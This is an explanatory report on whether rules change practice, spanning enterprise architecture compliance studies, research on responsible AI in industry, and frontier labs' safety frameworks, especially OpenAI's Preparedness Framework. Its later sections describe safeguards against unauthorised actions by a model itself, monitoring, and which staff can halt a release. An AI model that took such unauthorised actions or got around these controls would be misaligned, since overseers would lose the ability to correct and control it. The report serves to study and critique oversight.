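Projects themselves gained less from compliance. It was modestly associated with their quality and their handling of complexity (0.10 each), and more weakly with their handling of risk (0.06). It was not significantly associated with keeping to budgets or deadlines, and about 60 per cent of those who answered saw no difference between complying and other projects in either respect. Just over half said complying projects started more slowly.

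The second analysis found the same imbalance. Its model accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in benefits to the organisation but only 14 per cent of the variation in benefits to projects. The 60 per cent is probably inflated, because the model predicts some of a person's opinions about architecture largely from their other opinions about it.

*Compliance Assessments of Projects Adhering to Enterprise Architecture* (Foorthuis, Hofman and colleagues, 2012) compares architecture rules to a contract that everyone has reason to sign but not always to keep. A project that builds its own customer database may finish sooner, while the whole organisation pays for the duplicate. If nobody checks, the project manager has little reason to take the slower route, so assessment might make projects more likely to follow the rules.

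### What the survey cannot establish

All the answers describe a single period, so the survey can't show whether the techniques or the compliance came first. Managers may promote an architecture because projects already follow it, and organisations may find it easier to introduce assessments where most projects would pass. Each respondent also rated the techniques, the compliance and the benefits, so someone enthusiastic about architecture might rate all three highly. Foorthuis and colleagues tested for this kind of bias and found no sign of it, and their main results held after they adjusted for the organisation's size and sector. Such tests are a poor substitute for measuring compliance independently of respondents' opinions.

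The sample also has problems. About 12 per cent of the people contacted gave a valid response, and many of them were reached through architecture circles, which would include few employees of companies that had given up on architecture.

Nobody inspected the projects, and inspection would not have been straightforward. Foorthuis and colleagues devised an inspection method that checks separately for correctness, justification, consistency and completeness. After trying it on a real project, they concluded that such assessments cannot be assumed to be objective. One of their sample rules requires projects to identify data "suitable for re-use" and put them in shared stores, but two competent assessors could easily disagree about which data are suitable. The researchers recommend making such rules more concrete before testing anyone against them.

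### Rule-writers and rule-users

The people who wrote the rules had a noticeably higher opinion of them than the people who had to apply them. These figures from the first study leave out respondents who did both:

| Judgement | Rule-writers who agreed | Rule-users who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture is, in general, a good instrument | 71.0% | 53.3% |
| It is a good frame of reference for communication | 53.5% | 35.6% |
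| Complying projects deliver the desired quality more often | 75.4% | 42.3% |
| Complying projects deal better with risks | 60.8% | 33.3% |
| Complying projects deal better with complexity | 76.9% | 55.8% |
| The rules are frequently or always open to several interpretations | 20.8% | 39.8% |

Foorthuis and colleagues give reasons to distrust both groups. Architects are committed to architecture and may resist signs that it isn't working. Users see only their own project and have to do the extra work. I would trust users more on project quality and risk, which they observe directly, and architects more on benefits that appear only across many projects. The two groups may also have worked in different organisations, so some of the gap between their views could reflect real differences between workplaces.

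A project team has only the text of a rule and may not know what its author meant, so it can believe it has complied when the architect thinks it has not. At the university, the solution architects who had to follow the principles and standards also helped write them, which was a partial remedy.

Gilliland, van der Merwe and Kotzé look more closely at why users resist in *Human factors affecting enterprise architecture acceptance*, a small study of a chemical manufacturer. They distinguish adoption, a company's decision, from acceptance, each person's later response. They interviewed five people in different roles and a focus group of five more. Participants considered architecture a success in one of the company's sub-organisations, but staff in others did not readily accept it. Participants advised starting where the need to coordinate business and IT was greatest and showing regular results.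 They wanted architects to offer guidance as well as governance, and never to "hide behind governance". The study involved few people and didn't measure compliance, so its explanation of why acceptance varied is tentative. Its emphasis on guidance fits the Dutch finding on exchanges between architects and project staff better than the finding on help, which didn't last.

### A review board that changed little

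The US Defense Department's experience suggests that frequent assessment is not enough to produce excellent compliance. The law required the department to certify its larger business systems against the architecture. Every year, according to GAO, lower-level officials certified the systems and a higher-level body approved the certifications. A department official could truthfully have answered on the Dutch questionnaire that large projects were "always" assessed.

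For fiscal year 2014, the department certified 1,173 systems, with about $6.4 billion in spending. GAO found that the department had certified most of them as compliant but that the reviews behind the certifications needed improvement. The process was not aligned with the department's budget process, and it did not direct the department-wide board to focus on the costlier, more complex or riskier systems and leave detailed reviews of the others to lower levels. The department approved another 1,182 certification requests for fiscal year 2015, when few of its portfolio managers thought the architecture constrained what was built.

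The university's architects read a detailed design before construction began, while the Defense Department relied on programmes' unchecked assertions. The department also reviewed the same systems for certification every year, and it is hard to cut off money for a payroll system that people already depend on. These differences probably explain much of the contrast, but the two organisations differ too much in size for the comparison to isolate any one cause.

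The department improved its procedure for reviewing and certifying systems. According to GAO, by November 2019 it had implemented three of five recommendations on that procedure, but none of the five on the architecture that reviewers were supposed to use to judge the systems.

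## Have responsible AI frameworks changed daily work in ordinary technology companies?

Most of the evidence on responsible AI inside companies comes from asking the people who work there. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 such studies, published between 2019 and August 2025. The participants included data scientists, engineers, designers and managers, and the topics included fairness, privacy and safety. They conclude that responsible AI work has become better organised since about 2022. But most of the studies report that companies give this work low priority and that the guidance is too general to apply. Both can be true, since a company can hire a fairness specialist and then allow only a few days for testing before a launch.

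### From volunteers to job titles

The change is clearest in fairness testing. A fairness test of a model that ranks job applicants, for example, might compare how it ranks equally qualified men and women. In the studies from 2019 to 2022, many participants had never run such a test. Those who had were usually developers reacting to a public scandal or acting on their own initiative. Some found bias "by happenstance", and others started checking after "water cooler conversations". Some companies told staff to deal with public calamities instead of looking for harmful bias.

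Since 2023, participants have more often described established procedures. Smith and colleagues (2025) found that many fairness specialists had built dedicated pipelines for testing. Voria and colleagues (2024) found that testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where employers supported the use of fairness toolkits, which are software packages for measuring and reducing bias. Microsoft, IBM and Google publish such toolkits, but before 2022 few participants knew much about them. Some teams now look for bias in their data while still deciding what problem the model should solve.

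Documentation has changed in a similar way. In the earlier studies, staff often kept no record of how they had chosen their data or measures, so colleagues couldn't interpret the results. More recently, designated staff have recorded test results and failures that users report. In two studies, the quality of this documentation counted towards some practitioners' performance targets. Such targets give people a reason to keep records when they are busy, but can also lead them to keep records that nobody uses, which worries participants in some recent studies.

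Companies have also created jobs for responsible AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Deng and colleagues report that some have set up oversight boards, turned voluntary guidelines into mandatory checklists, or required AI tools to meet risk thresholds before deployment. The threshold requirement is, at least on paper, a release gate. The review therefore provides evidence that many companies have responsible AI staff and procedures, and that engineers at some of them do responsible AI work.

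### How much of the change is real?

Deng and colleagues infer the change mainly by comparing what different people said at different times. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some studies combining methods. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments. Almost all the evidence therefore comes from practitioners' own accounts, and someone who says their team tests for fairness may be describing its best project or official procedure.

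Some of the apparent growth in testing may come from a change in who researchers interview. Few companies had fairness specialists in 2019. More do now, so researchers can recruit them, and specialists are likely to describe routines that other teams in the same company don't follow. Smith and colleagues' participants, for example, specialised in fairness.

Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They thought people in their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than comparing two unrelated groups, but the finding concerns attitudes and doesn't show that anyone ran more tests.

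Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft publishes Fairlearn, one of the toolkits whose growing use they report. All nine had published studies that met the review's inclusion criteria. These interests might incline them to see progress, but they also describe the failures at length and warn that committees and paperwork can turn into "symbolic compliance", which satisfies regulators without changing what a company builds.

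The rise of specialist jobs is probably real, because people seldom misreport whether a job exists, but the spread of routine testing is less certain. The findings may also not apply to every company or system, since only nine of the papers included participants from Asia and most concern models that classify or predict, not generative AI. Deng and colleagues list the leading AI labs among the places researchers still need to study.

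### Who knows the frameworks?

Deng and colleagues say that practitioners are increasingly building high-level frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, into their organisations' procedures. They cite two studies from 2024, one on conflicts of values between large technology companies and their employees, and the other on designers and transparency standards. These studies may show that some teams draw on NIST's framework, but they can't establish how common this is.

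Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries about their familiarity with AI governance frameworks in August and September 2024. They recruited 276 through Prolific, a paid survey platform, and 138 through online forums and social media. About three-quarters had experience of developing AI. Of these, between 58 and 62 per cent were at least "somewhat familiar" with each of eight governance initiatives, including NIST's framework and the EU AI Act. For NIST's framework, the share was 36 percentage points lower among people without such experience. Someone can become somewhat familiar with a framework by reading a news article about it, so these figures are weak evidence of use.

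Managers were the most familiar with the governance initiatives, and quality assurance and security staff the least. The differences between roles were statistically significant for these initiatives (p = 0.0008) but not for general ethics principles such as fairness and accountability (p = 0.10). People in most jobs recognise the values, but managers are more likely to know the documents meant to put them into practice. This could be a problem where the staff who test a product don't know what the framework requires them to test. Yet 92 per cent of quality assurance staff said they considered ethics principles at least occasionally, compared with 85 per cent of developers. The quality assurance group had 20 or fewer people, so neither finding about it is very reliable.

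Familiarity with the initiatives also varied by region. North Americans knew every initiative best except the EU AI Act, which Europeans knew best. Surprisingly, Europeans reported the least familiarity with every general principle except privacy, whereas Deng and colleagues' review found consistently higher awareness among European practitioners, who often mentioned EU regulation. Baldwin and colleagues' regional difference was not significant after adjustment for the number of tests, so it is weak evidence against the review. The two sources agree that Europeans know about privacy, which EU law has long regulated.

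The survey also asked what companies and their staff do:

| Reported practice | Who answered | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains employees in AI ethics | Managers | 60% |
| It has ethics guidelines for developing and deploying AI | Managers | 60% |
| It has an AI ethics committee | Managers | 55% |
| It regularly audits AI systems for compliance with ethics rules | Managers | 52% |
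| It assesses ethics-related risks and impacts | Developers | 64.5% |
| It assesses ethics-related risks and impacts | Requirements analysts | About 53% |
| The respondent evaluates models' results to reduce bias | Developers | 60% |
| The respondent uses regular audits and testing to reduce bias | Developers | 44% |

A "yes" to these questions could mean very different things, as it did when Bromley and colleagues asked about strategic plans. When Baldwin and colleagues asked developers about their company's risk and impact assessments, one answered "Peer reviews" and another described studying past cases and possible pitfalls.

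People who knew more about the governance initiatives also said they considered ethics principles more often. On five-point scales, each additional point of familiarity was associated with about a quarter of a point more in frequency, after adjusting for experience and knowledge of the principles themselves. Baldwin and colleagues conclude that knowing about the initiatives drives ethical practice, but ethical practice could also lead people to learn about the initiatives. A developer whose employer requires an impact assessment may learn about the EU AI Act while filling in the form. People who want to appear conscientious may also rate themselves highly on both questions.

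### Little time and vague guidance

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often give responsible AI less priority than other AI development. Of the 107 papers published in 2023 or later, at least 67 must report this, even if every earlier paper did too. The count treats a paper that mentions the problem in passing the same as one devoted to it. Still, the new jobs and procedures have clearly not made the complaint rare.

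Product teams usually set the timetable, and fairness specialists have to fit their tests into it. Participants in studies by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues said this left time for only superficial checks. Engineers are often assigned to build the main model first, and managers tend to resist responsible AI work that would cost money or delay a launch. The work is even harder for startups, which are trying to survive and seldom have a team dedicated to it.

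More than 100 papers report that the guidance is too abstract. By the same calculation, at least 47 of them date from 2023 or later. Bughin surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe in 2024. Their companies struggled to apply the guidelines published by large technology firms, mainly because these didn't correspond to particular stages of development.

A principle may require the job-applicant model to be fair, but a team could measure fairness in different ways. It could test for disparate impact by comparing the shares of men and women whom the model recommends, or for equal opportunity by comparing those shares among qualified applicants only. A model can pass one test and fail the other, so someone has to decide which matters more for this job. Across several studies from 2021 to 2025, practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits often didn't understand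 such differences.

More than 120 papers report that practitioners lack expertise or training, and this can make a completed test worthless. Balayn and colleagues (2023) found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit, appropriate or not, and then used the measures they had picked to justify the model. In a 2022 study, some participants tried to prevent sex discrimination by deleting the data on sex, although a model can often infer sex from other details. An auditor who checked only whether a test had taken place would miss these cases of means–ends decoupling.

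Many researchers call for more specific guidance, but only 19 of the 161 papers proposed tools tailored to a particular application, field or stage of development. Enterprise architects had a similar problem with TOGAF.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, object to treating all this as a failure to carry out principles. They interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems for combating human trafficking, from police, companies, research and groups that support survivors. The participants were often strongly committed to ethics, but their professions led them to notice different problems and to disagree about what responsible action required. For example, a system might search escort advertisements for signs of trafficking, but these also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. The seemingly technical choice of which signs to count affects whom the police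 investigate. No principle settles that choice in advance, and people often work out what a principle means only when they face a case like this. If so, we can't always check whether engineers followed a principle, because it contained no definite instruction, but we can still check whether they followed the procedures their company derived from it.

### One fairness checklist

A checklist is an obvious way to make principles more specific. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed one with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Most earlier checklists consisted of yes-or-no questions and were designed with few practitioners. In 14 initial interviews about how people dealt with fairness problems, the researchers found that most efforts were improvised and depended on committed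 individuals.

Meanwhile, they drafted a checklist with six to fourteen items for each of six stages, from first imagining a system to changing it after launch. In the first round of workshops, participants marked which items would be easy or hard to carry out and suggested changes. In the second, they discussed storyboards of how a team might use the checklist. One storyboard showed a product manager adapting it for the team and making sure that people followed it.

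Participants thought that a checklist could turn improvised work into a regular process and support colleagues who raised concerns. But they expected it to work only if it fitted how their teams already worked and the company's culture supported it. The list also left a lot for teams to decide. One item read only "Define fairness criteria", without specifying which measure to choose. Madaio and colleagues considered this openness unavoidable, and suggested that the main benefit of an ethics checklist might be to start discussions that would not otherwise happen.

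The version of *AI Fairness Checklist* that Microsoft published, by Madaio, Stark and colleagues, warns that checking each demographic group separately can hide harm to people who belong to several. A model might treat women and Black applicants each well on average but treat Black women badly. A team that also checks combinations of groups has many more comparisons to make, so improving the checklist can add to the team's work.

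*Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a 2024 paper by Madaio, Chen and colleagues with the same lead researcher, examined how practitioners might adapt a fairness checklist to their own circumstances. In their review, Deng and colleagues say that data scientists, product managers and others rewrote checklist items and fitted them into their existing workflows and tools. They call this "a notable shift" from 2020, when teams rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work.

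This comparison is weaker than it sounds. The 2020 study mainly designed a checklist, so it is not a good baseline for how often teams used one. Studying how people adapt a checklist also doesn't establish that they complete it before each launch. Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan co-wrote the review and both checklist studies, so they know the work well but are not independent judges of it.

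Rewriting a checklist can make it more useful or less demanding. A team building a speech recogniser might replace a vague item about "groups" with a list of accents to test, or it might delete the item because the recordings are expensive. The university that Kotusev studied discarded most of TOGAF when adapting it. To judge whether adapting a fairness checklist has worked better, we would need to know which items teams removed and whether anyone outside the team had to agree to the removals.

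### Does reading a code of ethics change a decision?

A company could also simply ask its developers to follow a code of ethics. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this approach in an experiment (*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, 2018). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, first adopted its code in 1972 and says the code should serve as a basis for ethical decisions.

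The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. One randomly assigned group read that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. The other read that it was built on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code, and could open the full text. Participants then chose between two actions, or said they were unsure, for each of 11 dilemmas based on real situations.

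One dilemma resembled a dispute between Waymo and Uber, in which an engineer had taken self-driving car source code home. Participants chose between copying data to a personal hard drive to work at home and staying late at the office. Among the professionals, 84 per cent chose to stay late, both in the group that saw the code of ethics and in the group that didn't. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any of the 11 dilemmas, for either students or professionals. They also tracked students' use of the web page, and excluding two who had barely looked at the material didn't change the results.

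The experiment is better evidence about cause than almost anything in the interview studies, because participants didn't choose whether to see the code. But both groups learned that their employer valued ethics, so it shows only that the code added nothing detectable to that general message. It also couldn't rule out modest effects. On a dilemma about the responsibility to report a problem, 71 per cent of professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 59 per cent of those who didn't. In a sample of 105, that gap could be chance or a real effect that a larger experiment would have confirmed. Participants also didn't face the deadlines or impatient managers they would face at work.

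McNamara and colleagues did find one difference among the students, in a dilemma about software designed to cheat an emissions test, as Volkswagen's had done. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would build the software, and the other students were significantly more willing. The researchers suggest that connecting decisions to well-known scandals might work better than a code of ethics. However, they didn't randomly assign students to know about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

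Earlier research on codes of ethics has produced mixed results. In *Ethics in AI through the practitioner's view*, Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2024) say that multiple studies consistently show that codes substantially influence decisions in computing. One of these, a 2010 survey of 276 professionals, found that having an ethics policy affected how they judged some situations. McNamara and colleagues cite several experiments in other fields where codes reduced unethical choices and others where they had no significant effect. Pant and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Harrington as evidence that codes influence professionals' conduct, while McNamara and colleagues report that the same study found little effect on computer misuse.

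Controlled experiments have remained rare in research on responsible AI. Deng and colleagues found only two among the 161 studies they reviewed, and their review doesn't report what either tested. More of the later work examines whether practitioners can use a particular tool. Boyd reported in 2021 that datasheets, documents that describe how a dataset was made and what it contains, helped machine learning engineers notice ethical issues in training data. Datasheets may be more helpful than a general code of ethics because they give engineers information about the dataset they are working with, but noticing an issue doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it.

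### Ethics staff and product decisions

The ethics staff companies have hired since 2018 are often the people expected to get problems fixed. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 engineers, managers, researchers and others in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. They asked separately whether these staff had established regular practices and whether those practices changed products.

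The responsible AI staff in the study had made some progress by adding steps to product release processes, establishing standard documents, and building technical tools that other teams could reuse. Much of this depended on personal relationships, because many companies hadn't defined how product teams should work with them. An earlier study found that some ethics staff "piggybacked" on existing procedures, for example by adding a fairness checklist to the privacy review. This is a sensible way to add a check before release when staff lack the authority to create a new review.

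Ethics staff had much less success in changing products. Product teams made the decisions, and ethics staff could usually only try to persuade them. They struggled to justify delaying a feature because of a harm that hadn't happened yet, and they needed support from senior managers who might later withdraw it. Ahlawat and colleagues describe a significant disconnect between the practices and the direction of the products. Rakova and colleagues had reported in 2021 that companies often reacted to problems haphazardly and that nobody was clearly accountable for decisions. Some companies have since set up algorithm review boards, but Deng and colleagues report that these are rare and often lack clear authority.

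Ethics staff did persuade product teams when they argued that a change would help the company comply with regulation or improve the product's quality. Deng and colleagues also found that practitioners won support by citing legal duties, including laws not yet in effect, and by showing that customers wanted the change. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can release and learn from.

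These arguments leave out many ethical questions. If a chatbot gives worse answers in Spanish than in English, ethics staff can report it as a defect. If a hiring model may break discrimination law, they can ask the lawyers for help. But suppose a company wants to sell software that monitors employees' moods, in a country where this is legal, and the software works well. An ethics specialist who thinks the company shouldn't sell it can't use either argument, even if the company's published principles promise respect for human dignity.

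All the participants worked on ethics. Product managers might have said that they took many suggestions and rejected only the impractical ones, or that they would have fixed the defects anyway. It is also unclear how much the companies' own principles contribute when a product does change. A team that alters a hiring model because its lawyers fear a lawsuit is responding mainly to the law, though the principles may have contributed indirectly if they led the company to employ someone who noticed the problem and told the lawyers.

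## What do the AI labs' safety frameworks require of their staff?

Most responsible AI principles name a value and leave teams to work out how to apply it. Frontier safety frameworks are closer to procedures, because they link test results to safeguards and safeguards to release decisions. The more definite those links are, the more the frameworks could change an engineer's work.

### The common structure

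Most of the frameworks have the same five steps. The lab names a risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks, and sets a capability threshold for it. Staff test each new model against the threshold and add safeguards if the model has reached it. Someone then decides whether the model can go ahead.

METR found that all twelve frameworks published by December 2025 describe safeguards for released models, and eleven cover protecting a model's weights from theft. But only nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. The framework of Cohere, a company that sells models to businesses, sets neither condition.

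The leading labs also define their thresholds differently, as their wording on weapons in December 2025 shows. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, beyond what tools available in 2021 could give them. Google DeepMind asked whether a model's help to people with low to medium resources would add to the expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Testers could investigate the first two by comparing how novices perform a laboratory task with and without the model. For Google DeepMind's threshold, they would also have to estimate how many people would attempt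 an attack and how much damage the attacks would do.

Anthropic has since replaced the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that METR quotes (2.2) with version 3.0, which has weaker commitments to pause.

### Is OpenAI's framework still current?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is worth following in detail because it specifies a document or a decision-maker for nearly every step. However, OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The company had concluded that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

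OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new version of its Preparedness Framework by mid-November, so the April 2025 version seems to be the latest. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, still applied the 2025 definition of the highest cyber threshold to the company's new model, Astra. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation for training runs and said the company was "working on a framework" to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed posts from 7 October to 9 November, including an update to the company's rules for how models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework.

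### The cyber threshold, step by step

OpenAI tracks its models' cyber abilities because they could lead to "severe harm", which the company defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Staff must maintain a threat model, an account of how a model's abilities could lead to such harm. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, must approve the threat model.

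There are two thresholds for cyber ability, High and Critical. A model has High ability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws. A model has Critical ability if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks for them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

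Neither definition includes a number, so two competent testers could disagree about whether a target was "reasonably hardened", much as Dutch assessors could disagree about which data were "suitable for re-use".

The rest of the procedure applies to any model that OpenAI thinks has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an earlier report on safeguards already covers the risk:

| Step | Who must act, and when | What they must produce | What OpenAI left open |
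|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Staff, before deployment | A Capabilities Report with the results of automated tests | Which tests to run and which scores matter |
| Judge its ability | The advisory group, after reading the report | A finding on the threshold, or a request for deeper tests | How to weigh scores against other evidence |
| Choose safeguards | Staff, before deployment for High ability and also during development for Critical | A Safeguards Report | Which safeguards to use and how well they must work |
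| Recommend | The advisory group, after reading both reports | A recommendation with reasons | How much risk reduction is sufficient |
| Decide | The chief executive or a delegate | A decision on release | How much remaining risk to accept |
| Oversee | The board's Safety and Security Committee, when it considers this necessary | Nothing specific | Which decisions to review |

OpenAI's safety framework requires staff to test a new model before selling access to it if, for example, it writes code much better than its predecessor. Staff must also test an agent that only employees will use if it substantially extends what OpenAI's systems can do, and they may need to retest an old model if customers will be able to modify it. During development, OpenAI will choose a point at which to apply the framework only if its own forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

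The testing instructions are fairly demanding. Testers should use the most capable settings, the best supporting software available, and a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because they might otherwise mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. An engineer who tested only the ordinary product would clearly be breaking these instructions.

The instructions on interpreting the results are much looser. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached High or Critical ability, but the framework doesn't list them. A score above a threshold doesn't decide the model's level by itself, because the advisory group makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. The group can ask for a "deep dive", a closer examination by human experts or outside evaluators. OpenAI promises independent testing only if it decides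 that a deployment warrants it and "when available and feasible".

If the group finds that the model has High cyber ability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. It also requires safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself before large-scale use inside the company. Staff list the ways severe harm could happen, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure whether the safeguards work and what result would be good enough. For example, they can train the model to refuse, monitor its users or verify customers' identities, but OpenAI says its examples are not a definitive checklist. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the labs' safety policies, objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is a good objection, because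 the people who build a safeguard may also propose the standard it has to meet.

The security rules for High models are much more specific. Employees must log in with multi-factor authentication from company-managed devices, and OpenAI must log and review their access. More than one person should approve a change to critical infrastructure. On-call staff must watch for security incidents around the clock. Engineers and auditors can easily tell whether staff have followed these rules. But OpenAI modelled the rules on security standards used well beyond AI, so it might have adopted many of them without a safety framework.

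OpenAI requires staff to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber ability until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 of the framework contains no such standard, because OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI also left itself to decide when the standard was good enough. When it judged Astra to be Critical, it said the safeguards had to cover both misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It released Astra two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

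### Who can stop the release?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't stop a release. It can ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can also decide without the group's participation, since the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Only the board can overrule the chief executive, through a committee that may reverse decisions but doesn't have to review them.

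A safety engineer at OpenAI who thinks the misuse filters are too weak can say so in the Safeguards Report or raise a concern under a separate company policy. OpenAI promises to investigate reported violations of the framework and to document the advisory group's decisions and reasons. Employees may also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. These records could make it awkward for an executive to ignore a warning. Still, the engineer has less power than the enterprise architects at the university Kotusev studied, who had to approve a project before anyone could build it.

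OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

OpenAI added more checkpoints in November 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review gives reviewers a chance to find problems before employees depend on the model, unlike the US Defense Department's yearly certification of existing systems.

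### Twelve frameworks scored on 65 criteria

OpenAI is not unusually vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores the same twelve companies that METR covered on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The researchers work at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. They published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each company on each criterion.

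Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51 per cent, the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks, and what the company discloses | 20% | 75% |
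| Risk treatment | Safeguards and evidence that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks and working out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable and which measurements show it | 17% | 28% |

The medians barely differ between dimensions, but the peer ceilings differ much more. At least some companies have written good rules on most aspects of governance, but none has come close to the researchers' standard on analysis. This demanding standard requires a company to state the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept, and then to derive paired thresholds from that. For example, a lab might commit to having filters that block 99 per cent of misuse attempts if a model completes half of a set of realistic cyberattacks. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk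 it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had identified before.

The governance results are also poor. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a position resembling an executive risk officer, a senior person whose main job is managing risk. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development, so a manager could consider a pause, reject it and still comply.

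Anthropic's score of 34 per cent depends on which criteria the researchers chose and how they weighted them, so it doesn't mean that the company does a third of what is needed for safety. The researchers took their ideal from a 2025 paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote this study. Researchers who valued flexibility more would have written different criteria. The finding that so many companies omit internal audit depends much less on these choices.

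### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. One of the index's six domains covers safety frameworks. That domain's four indicators have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions, so the two assessments use similar criteria for a good framework.

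The index gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade, a B-minus, followed by OpenAI's with a C-plus, Google DeepMind's with a C and Meta's with a C-minus. It concludes that companies have published fuller frameworks, but that they "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". It recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and that OpenAI stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group.

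OpenAI's framework clearly gives the chief executive the final decision, and the institute objects to that. It had a different concern about Google DeepMind, where it could not tell which internal body could halt a deployment independently of executives. Based on the published framework, a Google DeepMind engineer who wanted to stop a launch might not know whom to convince.

Adding numbers to a framework wouldn't be enough to fix it. METR named xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as one of two developers whose policies rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. But the institute found that xAI, whose framework received a D, had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

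### The case for leaving discretion

The labs can reasonably reply to these criticisms that nobody yet knows which tests best predict that a model will enable a catastrophe, so a detailed rule written early would probably be wrong, and staff would then have to follow a bad rule or ignore it. Microsoft, as quoted by METR, defends its qualitative thresholds on these grounds, saying they "offer important flexibility" while the understanding of these risks is still developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) makes the related point that the company first published its framework in 2023, well before models had such abilities, as a guide for identifying progress and then planning what to do.

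OpenAI's revisions support the argument. In 2025 it removed the "low" and "medium" capability levels because, by its own account, they had played no part in the work. It also stopped judging safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now called "flawed". Testing whether a protected model still looks capable is a poor substitute for finding out whether determined attackers can get around the protection, although a company might also call a rule flawed because it is inconvenient.

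Numerical thresholds can also go out of date quickly. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It also had experts assess the model against a well-defended browser and operating system. If the framework had relied on a fixed ExploitBench score, staff would have had trouble telling whether the model had crossed the threshold through skill or memory.

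Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field and that discretion may be pragmatic. But they point out that aviation and nuclear power developed their safety rules partly by learning from accidents, and that some AI accidents could be too large or irreversible to learn from in this way.

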